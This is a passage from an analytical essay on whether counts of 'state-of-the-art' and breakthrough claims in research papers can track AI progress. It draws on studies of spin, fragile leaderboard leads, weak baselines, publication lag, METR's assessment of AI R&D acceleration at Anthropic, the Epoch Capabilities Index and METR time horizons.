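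The strength of early results may matter less than expected. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a study of 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals. The treatments that advanced to human trials had reduced brain damage in animals about as much as those that did not.

Ioannidis also shows how a claim can match its paper's data and still be wrong. In 1994, *Nature* announced on its cover the discovery of a gene for osteoporosis. The paper, based on a few hundred people, claimed that variants of the gene explained 75% of the genetic variation in bone density. Three years later the team acknowledged a laboratory error and reported a weaker link. A study about 100 times larger eventually found no link with bone density or fractures. The original paper could have passed a spin audit because its conclusion agreed with its faulty results.

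Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues included only articles that promised a medical use, so their 101 articles have no comparison group to show whether such a promise is useful for forecasting. If 5% of similar discoveries without a promise had also led to licensed treatments, the promise would carry no information. If only 0.5% had, it would be a valuable signal, even though 95% of the promises went unfulfilled.

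### Superlatives in cancer news

The same gap limits what forecasters can learn from dramatic words in the news. For *The Use of Superlatives in Cancer Research*, Abola and Prasad searched Google News for ten terms, including "breakthrough", "game changer" and "miracle", in stories about cancer drugs. They searched from 21 to 25 June 2015, according to McCarthy (2015), *Superlatives are commonly used in news coverage of cancer drugs, study finds*.

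The Incidental Economist's *I couldn’t love this study more* describes a study that found 94 articles over five days that used superlatives 97 times about 36 drugs. The US regulator had not approved half of the drugs for any use. For 14% of the 36 drugs, no studies in humans supported the praise. Journalists supplied just over half of the superlatives and doctors 27%, so the exaggeration did not come only from the press.

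An unapproved drug can still turn out to be a breakthrough, and news concentrates on new drugs. Without similar figures for drugs that journalists described in plain terms, we can't tell whether the drugs described with superlatives were better. The study does show that writers used superlatives before the evidence could justify them. A count of "breakthrough" in the news would therefore rise with early excitement, whether or not patients later benefited.

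### Checking claims in AI papers

The 60% rate of spin in failed trials does not apply directly to AI. Few AI papers name a primary outcome in advance, so readers cannot tell which result the researchers meant to rely on. Researchers also rarely publish papers on new methods that failed. *How (Not) To Write a Software Engineering Abstract* (2025) notes that spin in software engineering can take many more forms than those assumed in the medical studies.

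*'Spin' in published biomedical literature* describes the closest medical parallel, a set of 43 wound-care trials that did not clearly name a primary outcome. In the main text, 32 of them reported at least one non-significant result, but only 12 did so in the abstract. Without a clear primary outcome, researchers were free to fill the abstract with favourable results.

AI researchers have the same freedom when they test a model on many benchmarks. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one, and which of them scores higher on each of ten benchmarks is a coin toss. The new model then has an 83% chance of winning on at least four. The researchers could truthfully write in the abstract that it beats the old model on four benchmarks, and no sentence in the paper would contradict its data. A reader could discover the problem only from the other six results, if they were published.

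Spin is therefore harder to detect in AI papers than in medical trials, but AI researchers can recheck the results much faster. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues had to wait about 20 years to learn what became of the 101 discoveries they tracked. If developers release a model, or let outsiders use it, another team can often repeat a benchmark test within days. A forecaster can then rely on the new score and ignore how the paper described the old one.

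This advantage depends on access to data and code. Among the medical-imaging studies that Nagendran and colleagues reviewed, only four of 81 had public data and only six had available code. Repeating a benchmark also tests less than a clinical trial does. Even if a second team had confirmed the cataract program's 98% score on its original cases, the program would still have misdiagnosed about one child in eight in the randomised trial.

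## What a state-of-the-art claim establishes

A SOTA claim gives a result's rank but not the size of the improvement. Five records in a row may add a total of five points on one benchmark and thirty on another.

The rank also holds only for one test and one set of competitors. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI*, distinguishes a better score on a fixed benchmark from a better method, and both from a better solution to the real problem. A higher score may come from a larger model, more tuning, luck or familiarity with the test. A program that restores photographs from unknown cameras might be a greater advance than its rivals but score slightly lower on the standard benchmark, so its developers could not claim a state-of-the-art result.

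### How many records luck can produce

A count of records could still help a forecaster if every record were genuine. Imagine a field that makes no progress, where the scores of successive papers differ only by luck. The second paper has a one-in-two chance of the best score so far, the third has a one-in-three chance, and so on. The expected number of records in *n* papers is therefore:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*

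That is about 5.2 records in 100 papers and 7.5 in 1,000. A stagnant field would soon run out of records, so a steady stream of them would be good evidence of progress.

*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews research on a technique for training programs when examples of one category are rare. Of 69 studies that proposed a method, 68 reported their own as the best overall, although 41 of these mentioned an exception. In a field like this, counting such claims is almost the same as counting papers that propose methods. Whenever a later study tested an earlier winner, that method ranked below the new one. The only study to report no advantage over simple methods was also the only one with a protocol registered in advance.

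Authors can keep finding records because they choose the tests and the competitors, and because small tests leave plenty of room for luck.

### What an average score hides

Many benchmarks combine several tasks, and developers usually claim SOTA for the best average. Oh argues that readers expect more from the phrase. They assume that the improvement is large enough to matter, that the model wins on most tasks, and that its lead does not depend on one or two of them. Oh tests these assumptions with three numbers, which all start from the difference between two models' scores on each task:

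effect size = average difference / standard deviation of the differences

win rate = tasks on which the leader scores higher / all tasks

breakdown point = fewest tasks whose removal ends the lead / all tasks

Oh calls a lead fragile if its effect size is at most 0.2, its win rate is at most 60%, or its breakdown point is at most 20%. The invented scores below show how a model can have the best average and still lose on most tasks.

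| Task | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92 | 62 | +30 |
| Translation | 68 | 71 | −3 |
| Summarising | 74 | 75 | −1 |
| Programming | 61 | 65 | −4 |
| Law | 80 | 82 | −2 |
| Average | 75 | 71 | +4 |

Model A's average lead is 4 points and the differences have a standard deviation of 14.6, so the effect size is 4 / 14.6, or 0.27, which passes. But model A wins only on arithmetic, one of the five tasks, so its win rate is 20%. Without arithmetic, model B would lead by 73.25 to 70.75, so the breakdown point is also 20%. Model A's developers could truthfully claim the best average, but model B is the better choice for anyone who doesn't need arithmetic.

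Oh applied the three tests to ten public leaderboards, comparing every pair among the top 20 models (14 on the two time-series leaderboards). The fragility rate is the share of pairs in which the higher-ranked model fails at least one test.

| Leaderboard | What it tests | Tasks | Fragility rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Multiple-choice questions | 57 | 39% |
| Open VLM | Understanding images and text | 29 | 42% |
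| LiveBench | Regularly updated questions for language models | 21 | 44% |
| Open ASR | Speech transcription | 8 | 46% |
| VBench | Video generation | 16 | 54% |
| TabArena, regression | Predicting numbers from tables of data | 13 | 58% |
| TabArena, multiclass | Sorting table rows into several categories | 8 | 59% |
| TabArena, binary | Sorting table rows into two categories | 30 | 61% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | Forecasting time series | 72 | 62% |
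| TSFM-Bench, squared error | The same forecasts, scored differently | 72 | 75% |

Across all ten leaderboards, just over half of about 1,700 leads were fragile. The last two rows cover the same models and data, but squaring the errors lets one badly forecast dataset dominate the average. The results depend only modestly on the chosen limits, since the rates of fragile leads still ranged from 35% to 75% when Oh lowered the required win rate from 60% to 50%.

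These rates don't measure the share of SOTA claims that are false. Oh compared leaderboard entries, whether or not anyone had written a paper about them, and a model with a fragile lead still has the best average, which is what some users want. A low win rate may also mean only that a benchmark combines very different skills. However, adding more tasks of the same kind does not solve the problem. The fragility rate was 30% with 7 of the 57 MMLU subjects and 39% with all 57.

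The most useful result for a forecaster is that neighbouring models at the top of a ranking are hard to separate, while a leading model clearly beats one much further down. On HELM MMLU, 53% of leads were fragile among the top 10 models but only 20% among the top 60. SOTA claims usually compare neighbours, so they are much less reliable than comparisons between the best models from several years apart.

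### Small tests and lucky wins

Even on a single task, a new model can win by luck if the test is short. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect a real difference, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, by Dallas Card and colleagues, gives the example of two chatbots, one of which 65% of people prefer. A survey of 100 people would detect the preference more than 80% of the time, but a survey of 25 only about 30%.

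In 2020, Card and colleagues estimated the smallest gain that each part of the GLUE language test could detect with 80% power, and compared it with the average gain among papers that claimed state-of-the-art results. The table shows six parts of GLUE, with gains in percentage points.

| Part of GLUE | Test items | Smallest detectable gain | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
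| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest tests, the typical claimed gain was too small to detect reliably. On MRPC, for example, 0.63 points is about 11 items. When two models answer the same items, only the items that exactly one of them gets right help show which model is better. Suppose there are 85 such items (an invented figure), and the new model gets 48 of them right and the old model 37. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

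The paper estimates that only 46% of the comparisons it collected had adequate power. Low power makes statistically significant gains look too large, because a small test usually detects a modest gain only when chance inflates it. Published gains from small tests therefore tend to shrink when someone repeats the experiment.

GLUE is now a historical benchmark, but the problem remains. Oh notes that Chatbot Arena, a newer leaderboard that ranks chatbots by people's preferences, reports confidence intervals, but that such reporting is still rare. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examines benchmarks on which a language model grades the answers, and concludes that the improvements papers report are about as large as the measurement error. Only 19.8% of the papers it examined stated whether the researchers had repeated their evaluation.

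### Gains that do not add up

If each paper in a field improves on the last, scores should rise over the years. In 2009, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues checked this for search engines in *Relative Significance is Insufficient*. They collected scores from 108 papers, published from 1998 to 2008, that tested how well a program finds relevant documents. Many papers claimed significant improvements, but the scores on the main search tasks showed no upward trend. On one collection of documents, the free search program Terrier scored higher than all but four of the results published since its release in 2005.

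The papers managed this by using weak existing methods as the baselines for new ones to beat. They also used 83 different test collections, many of them subsets or combinations of 11 standard ones, so readers could seldom compare results across papers. Scores did improve on one task, finding key web pages on a topic.

In *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (2016), Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues dispute the most pessimistic reading of this survey. The survey's charts mix short queries with long ones, which give a search system more information. Among short queries alone, researchers had beaten the best early score more than once on every collection, and on some collections most published results beat it. But Kharazmi and colleagues also added newer techniques to a range of search systems and found that a gain over a weak system did not reliably predict a gain over a strong one, and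 that some techniques made strong systems worse.

Armstrong and colleagues compared published scores without rerunning the programs. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach reran programs that recommend products or articles. They could reproduce the results of only seven of the 18 deep-learning methods they found from leading conferences. Well-tuned simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, often beat six of the seven. The seventh did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

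One of the six was a 2018 program whose developers reported that it beat every competitor on three datasets. They did not say how they had tuned those competitors. In the rerun, the program came first on none of the three datasets. The test hides one item that each user chose and checks whether the program ranks it among its top five suggestions. On one dataset, the program succeeded for 42% of users, while recommending the most popular items to everyone succeeded for 54%. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible programs.

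*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that weak baselines can spread from one paper to the next. Metric learning trains a program to judge which images show the same kind of thing, such as the same species of bird. Many papers reported more than double the accuracy of a method from 2006. Musgrave and colleagues trained old and new methods with the same network, image processing and amount of tuning. The table shows how often an image's closest match showed the same kind of thing.

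| Images | Method from 2006 | Best method from 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products for sale | 73.1% | 76.2% |

The old method had looked so poor partly because an early implementation used only a small part of the training data in each step. Later papers kept citing that implementation's low scores instead of rerunning the method. Most papers in the field also chose the version of their model that scored best on the test images, which inflates the result.

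Newer evidence suggests that such comparisons are still common. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract results from 885 papers on networks of connected items, such as molecules or citations. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method had a significantly lower score than another paper had already published for it. In 38.5% of these cases, using the better score would have closed at least half the gap between that method and the best known result. The first figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because a paper may list dozens of scores and is counted even if only one is outdated. The software may also have matched some results from slightly different tests.

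Most of these audits concern fields where someone already suspected a problem. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined a broader sample of 36 prediction tasks from deep-learning papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. For each task, the language model Claude Opus 5 was asked to write a reasonable competing method that used no pretrained models and at most 30 minutes of computing. Its methods matched or beat the published ones on 12 tasks. The test somewhat favored the model, because it could usually see the score it had to beat and could train its own neural networks. Still, the published methods did better on the other 24 tasks, so a forecaster should not dismiss every claimed gain.

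### Reasoning models under fixed settings

Early research on reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, combined small tests with unequal conditions. Many papers tested these models on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines a model's random choices. On small tests, a single model's scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Running the same model on different computers changed its score by up to 8%.

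Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models on the same hardware and software, with suitable settings for each model. They averaged ten runs on the smallest tests, including AIME 2024, and three on the larger ones. Open-RS was one of several sets of models that different research teams had made by training the same small model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Its developers had reported gains of 10 to 15%. In the rerun, the starting model solved 28.7% of the AIME 2024 questions and the three Open-RS models solved 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, differences that are well within the noise.

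Some gains did survive. DeepScaleR, which had the same starting point, reached 37.0% and improved clearly across several tests. Reinforcement learning also produced real gains in models without earlier reasoning training. The most consistent improvements came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked solutions written by a stronger model. This method raised OpenThinker's score from its starting model's 12.3% to 30.5%, and from 7.3% to 26.0% on the 2025 competition.

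All these models are small and far behind current ones, so the rerun shows how unreliable a set of early claims was, but not how well reinforcement learning works today.

### Why AI improved anyway

Despite these failures, AI as a whole improved enormously over the same years. A few methods, together with larger models and more data, could have produced most of the gains while hundreds of small claims added almost nothing. Card and colleagues similarly note that it is hard to improve much on the previous best "except for rare transformative work, such as BERT", a language model that Google introduced in 2018.

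Metric-learning programs, for example, start from a general image-recognition network that other researchers have already trained. On the bird images, replacing the GoogleNet network with a newer one raised accuracy from 41.1% to 51.1% before any metric learning took place. More than a decade of new metric-learning methods produced no gain on the same images. Musgrave and colleagues describe a widely cited 2017 paper that used a stronger network than its competitors and claimed a huge improvement. The system was better, but probably not because of the method the paper proposed.

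A count cannot show this concentration because it gives every claim the same weight. If the Open-RS and OpenThinker teams each claim an improvement in an abstract, each adds one to the total, although one gain disappeared in the rerun and the other was 18 points. Or suppose 1,000 papers claim SOTA in each of two years. The count is the same even if none of the first year's gains are real and the second year has only one real gain, from a method that halves the error rate across the whole field.

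In some fields, the number of claims probably does rise soon after a breakthrough, as the tracking view predicts, because dozens of teams can apply a better network to their own tasks and claim genuine improvements. But in the SMOTE review, 68 of 69 studies already claimed the top place, so a breakthrough could hardly raise the share of papers with a claim. Stagnation need not lower that share either, since authors can always find a weaker baseline.

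Weighting each claim by its reported gain would not solve the problem either. In metric learning, papers claimed improvements of more than 100% over a method that turned out to be about as good as theirs, so claims of almost no real gain would have received some of the largest weights. A forecaster would need gains measured in independent reruns, and anyone who has those can measure progress without counting claims.

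## What research papers leave out or report late

Even if every author described results honestly, a count of novelty and breakthrough claims could signal progress only if papers covered the best AI systems soon after they appeared. A forecaster learns little about today's AI from an accurate paper about an old model. Some of the largest advances also never enter the collections of papers that researchers search.

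### How far tested models trail the frontier

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the language models that researchers test lag behind the best ones available. They searched OpenAlex, an open database of research publications, for records from January 2022 to April 2026 with terms such as "ChatGPT" or "large language model". They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of the 112,303 candidates and kept 18,574 papers that tested a named model, many in applied fields such as medicine and education.

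Their yardstick was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150 points. For each paper, they took the best model it tested and calculated:

gap = score of the frontier model on the test date − score of the best model tested

The median gap between the model a paper tested and the frontier was 10.45 points on the index, across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. That is larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9), a later and larger model from the same company. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the typical paper tested a model about ten months of progress behind. Only 17% of the papers tested the frontier model.

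The gap also grew by about 4 points a year, so the models in papers were improving by about 8.4 points a year, two-thirds as fast as frontier models. A forecaster who judged the pace of AI from the models in these papers would underestimate it by a third.

Gringras and Salahshoor could not determine why researchers test older models. Cost, limited access and habit are plausible reasons. In the first quarter of 2026, GPT-4o, from May 2024, was still most often the best model in a paper. Some papers may look more outdated than they are, because many authors write "ChatGPT" without a version. The audit treated these as GPT-3.5 by default. Guessing the version from the date instead lowered the median gap to 9.01 points.

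These papers mostly test existing models on practical tasks, whereas the counts of SOTA claims at NeurIPS and CVPR cover papers that often introduce new methods. The gap may well be different for those papers. In the audit, it varied by field, from 3.09 points for scientific reasoning to 12.63 for education.

### What assumed test dates do to the gap

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, but only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Assuming an earlier date makes the gap smaller, because the best models available then were less capable.

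| Test date | Median gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be the publication date | 14.84 |
| Assumed to be 180 days before publication | 10.45 |
| Assumed to be 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| Stated in the paper (746 papers) | 3.52 |

The first three rows use the stated date for the few papers that give one. The 180 days approximate the median time from submission to publication, so they leave out the time between running a test and submitting the paper. For journal articles, the test dates are probably earlier than assumed and the real gap is probably smaller than 10.45 points. Preprints would have the opposite effect, since researchers can post them within weeks.

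The 746 papers with stated dates also suggest a smaller gap, but they are not a random sample. Among papers with full text, 28% of those in medicine gave a date, compared with 5% in programming. Researchers who record the date may also take more care to choose a current model. The median researcher's model was probably between 3.5 and 10 points behind at the time of the test. The evidence that the gap grew is stronger, because the growth appeared under every assumed delay and on two other capability scales.

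The first row of the table is the most useful for a forecaster. It compares the tested model with the best one available when the paper came out, which is when a reader or a program could first find it. By then, the typical paper described a model almost 15 points behind the frontier, or about 14 months of progress. That gap hardly depends on the assumption about the disputed test date, which mainly affects how much of the delay came before the test and how much came after.

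### Old failures reported as limits of AI

Authors could prevent much of the confusion by naming the model in the abstract's conclusion. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts instead drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. This estimate, which is corrected for errors by the program that classified the abstracts, would be 50.2% or 58.6% if the correction relied on only one of the two human coders. The odds of such a general conclusion rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

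Gringras and Salahshoor give a hypothetical example in which a medical team tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without step-by-step reasoning or web search, and writes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. The claim would be fair if it named the model and its settings. Even full papers often omit the settings. Only 21.2% of full-text papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on.

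A text-mining program would date this failure by the year of publication. If it counted phrases such as "language models fail" in papers from 2026, it would partly be measuring models from 2024. The count could rise even while AI improved, if more teams were testing cheap or old models.

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warned about this pattern before ChatGPT existed. Bowman argued that many language-processing researchers, reacting against exaggerated claims about AI, had overcorrected by presenting the failures of outdated systems as limits of current technology. For example, Jia and Liang (2017) made question-answering programs fail by adding a misleading sentence to the text. Later papers kept citing the result as a weakness of the field's systems after much stronger models had replaced the ones they tested. Bowman thought that underclaiming would damage researchers'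 credibility and leave people unprepared for the effects of later advances.

ChatGPT appeared about a year later, and GPT-4 a few months after that. Both would have been hard to foresee from papers about the limits of 2019 models. The Frontier Lag audit shows that Bowman's worry about old results also applies to much of the literature on these newer models.

In the audit, papers with negative conclusions tested models about as close to the frontier as papers with positive ones did. The negative papers' models were an estimated 0.29 points closer, a difference that chance could explain, so the audit does not support the idea that pessimistic papers are especially outdated. Reports of success are also late. A paper announcing that AI can pass some professional exam may describe something that a better model could already do a year earlier, and a count of such papers would place the advance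 in the wrong year.

Nobody reran the tests for the audit, so it can't show how many of the reported failures would disappear with a frontier model, though some would surely remain. A gap of 10 points shows only that a paper is weak evidence about the best AI, whatever its conclusion.

### Breakthroughs outside the journals

Developers usually announce a new model in a company post, often with a system card, which describes how they tested it. Collections of conference or journal abstracts include neither. In 2026, OpenAI also began releasing major scientific results in company posts.

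In May OpenAI published a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, about how often pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company found it while evaluating an unreleased model. That August post added ten more results on long-standing open problems. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) lists later results, including a September proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion.

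On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more discoveries in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. One concerns how waves concentrate and settles the Kakeya conjecture. Another shows that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers, is false. The third concerns the mathematical foundations of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. OpenAI called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. Three weeks later it opened a blog for such work, which *Our new blog for science* describes as a place for scientists to share what they discover with AI.

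Mathematicians will write papers that explain and extend these results, so a broad enough search should eventually find traces of them. But those papers will appear months or years later, mostly classified under mathematics rather than AI, and mathematicians use few promotional words.

Adding the company's manuscripts to the corpus would barely help. If the three October manuscripts all had "state-of-the-art" in their abstracts, adding them to the 2025 NeurIPS papers would raise the share of abstracts with the phrase by about 0.04 percentage points. Three minor image recognition papers with the phrase would raise it by the same amount.

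The unit-distance disproof also shows that the best existing model may be unavailable to outsiders. The Frontier Lag audit compares papers only with publicly available models, so it understates how far the papers lag behind the most capable AI. Companies may also be disclosing less about the models they release. Gringras and Salahshoor cite the 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 over its last two releases. The transparency index rates how much developers disclose about their models, so it is only indirect evidence of how many papers they publish.

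### The evidence missing from METR's assessment

The rate of novelty and breakthrough claims should rise when AI progress accelerates. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that progress had probably accelerated at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, but most of the evidence remains secret.

METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main figures. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval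 of 1.5 to 2.8.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the acceleration may also be limited to tasks a program can grade. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%.

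Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. According to the report, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Claims in papers would be most useful to a forecaster if new methods appeared there before anyone had built them into a frontier model. But Anthropic wanted to avoid publishing methods that could help a competitor, and other companies have the same incentive. The advances most likely to give an early warning may therefore also be the least likely to be published.

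Anthropic's public wording was also more restrained than its private assessment. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was able to read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

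METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, although it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought the public report understated the acceleration. A program searching that report for bold language would have found little, since "not yet by a factor of 2" sounds cautious. The numerical difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" is tiny, but it changes the reader's impression.

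Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February 2026, had a similar gap between its conclusions and the published evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey, but gave only summaries of their results.

### How late a yearly count would register a jump

Some advances are kept secret and never published. Others reach journals, but slowly. Suppose a company releases a much better model in March, and a university team tests it and reports a large improvement. The dates below are invented, but the six months from submission to publication match the 180 days in the Frontier Lag audit.

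| Date | Event | Months since release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, year 1 | The company releases the model | 0 |
| 1 June, year 1 | The team finishes testing | 3 |
| 1 September, year 1 | The team posts a preprint and submits the paper | 6 |
| 1 March, year 2 | A journal publishes the paper | 12 |
| 1 April, year 2 | A database indexes it | 13 |
| 1 February, year 3 | The database has indexed all papers from year 2 | 23 |

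Suppose that every team takes equally long, and that the new model raises the share of papers with a claim from 20% to 26%. All year 1 papers predate the change, so the share for that year stays at 20%. In year 2, two months of papers come before the change and ten after it, so the average is 25%. The forecaster sees this figure in February of year 3, almost two years after the release. At 12.5 points a year, the frontier would have risen another 24 points on the Epoch index by then, about three times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

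Counting preprints would shorten the wait. A yearly count would be ready in January of year 2, ten months after the release. But only the last four months of year 1 would include the new model, so the year's average would be 22%, which reflects only a third of the full rise. A monthly count could show the whole rise by October of year 1, but each figure would be based on fewer papers, and conference deadlines make some months different from others.

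Some teams publish within weeks and others take years, which makes changes in the pace of progress harder to see. Suppose progress speeds up for one year and then returns to its normal pace, which should raise the claim rate by six points for one year. If half the papers appear one year later and half appear two years later, the claim rate will instead be three points higher in each of two years. A forecaster would see a longer and weaker acceleration than the real one.

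The same schedule suggests roughly when journals would reflect the acceleration that METR measured. Papers about a model released in October 2025 would start to appear in October 2026, so they would affect only the last three months of that year's count. The 2027 count would be the first to show the full effect, and it would be complete in February 2028, 15 months after METR published its estimate.

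## Claim counts compared with measured AI capability

Claim counts could still be useful if they show an acceleration in AI progress a year or two late, as long as they follow its pace. Checking whether they do requires a measure of capability that stays informative for several years, and few benchmarks last that long.

### How single benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to its maximum. Models may keep improving after that, but the benchmark can no longer measure the improvement. Oh cites a 2022 study by Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, which reported that many benchmarks saturated quickly but researchers kept using them to rank models.

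Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Scores have recently risen rapidly on FrontierMath, widely considered one of the hardest tests of mathematical reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that June, scored 88%.

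Contamination causes the opposite error, because a model's score can rise without any gain in capability if its training data include the test questions. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a 2024 audit of 255 ChatGPT studies in which researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark items to the models within a year. Rewording the questions can reveal the problem. Oh notes that models lose substantial accuracy on MMLU when the questions are paraphrased.

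Benchmark designers can reduce contamination by changing the questions. LiveBench replaces about a sixth of its questions each month, using recent competitions, papers and news articles. But models tested a year apart answer different questions, so their scores are harder to compare.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, avoids depending on any one test. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes how it combines scores from 41 benchmarks, most of which any given model has never taken. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. It assumes that a model's score depends on the model's capability and on the benchmark's difficulty and slope:

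expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
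| Expected score at an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Rise in ECI that takes a model from 20% to 80% | about 35 points | about 13 points |

ARC-AGI separates models of similar capability better, but it also saturates sooner.

Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to put the benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 0.1, and the old one has a difficulty of 120. A model that scores 82% on the old benchmark and 18% on the new one has a capability of 135, which is 15 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 15 points below the new one's, so the new benchmark's difficulty is 150. If an early model scored 50% on the old benchmark and a recent model scores 62% on the new one, their capabilities are 120 and 155, although they have no test in common. The real index estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, and gives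 each model a range of plausible values.

The formula also shows why raw scores are a poor guide to the speed of progress. Suppose a model series gains exactly ten points of capability a year, starting 20 points below the difficulty of a benchmark with a slope of 0.2. Its expected yearly scores are 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Someone who saw only those scores would conclude that progress had sped up and then stalled, even though capability grew at a constant rate.

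The scale has no natural units. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and measures other models relative to them. Epoch AI explains that a rate of 14 points a year means nothing by itself, but a rise from 7 to 14 points a year would mean progress had doubled in speed.

The index still inherits some weaknesses of its benchmarks. Developers can choose which results to report and can tune their models for popular tests. Epoch AI limits selective reporting by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards, but acknowledges that the index may overrate some models. Scores also change when new data arrive. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 in an earlier Epoch AI analysis and 153.06 in a later one. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some of its staff were co-authors, but Epoch AI runs the index independently.

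### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon uses a more natural unit, the time a human expert takes to complete a task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

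METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and records their times. It then runs each AI agent on every task six times and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

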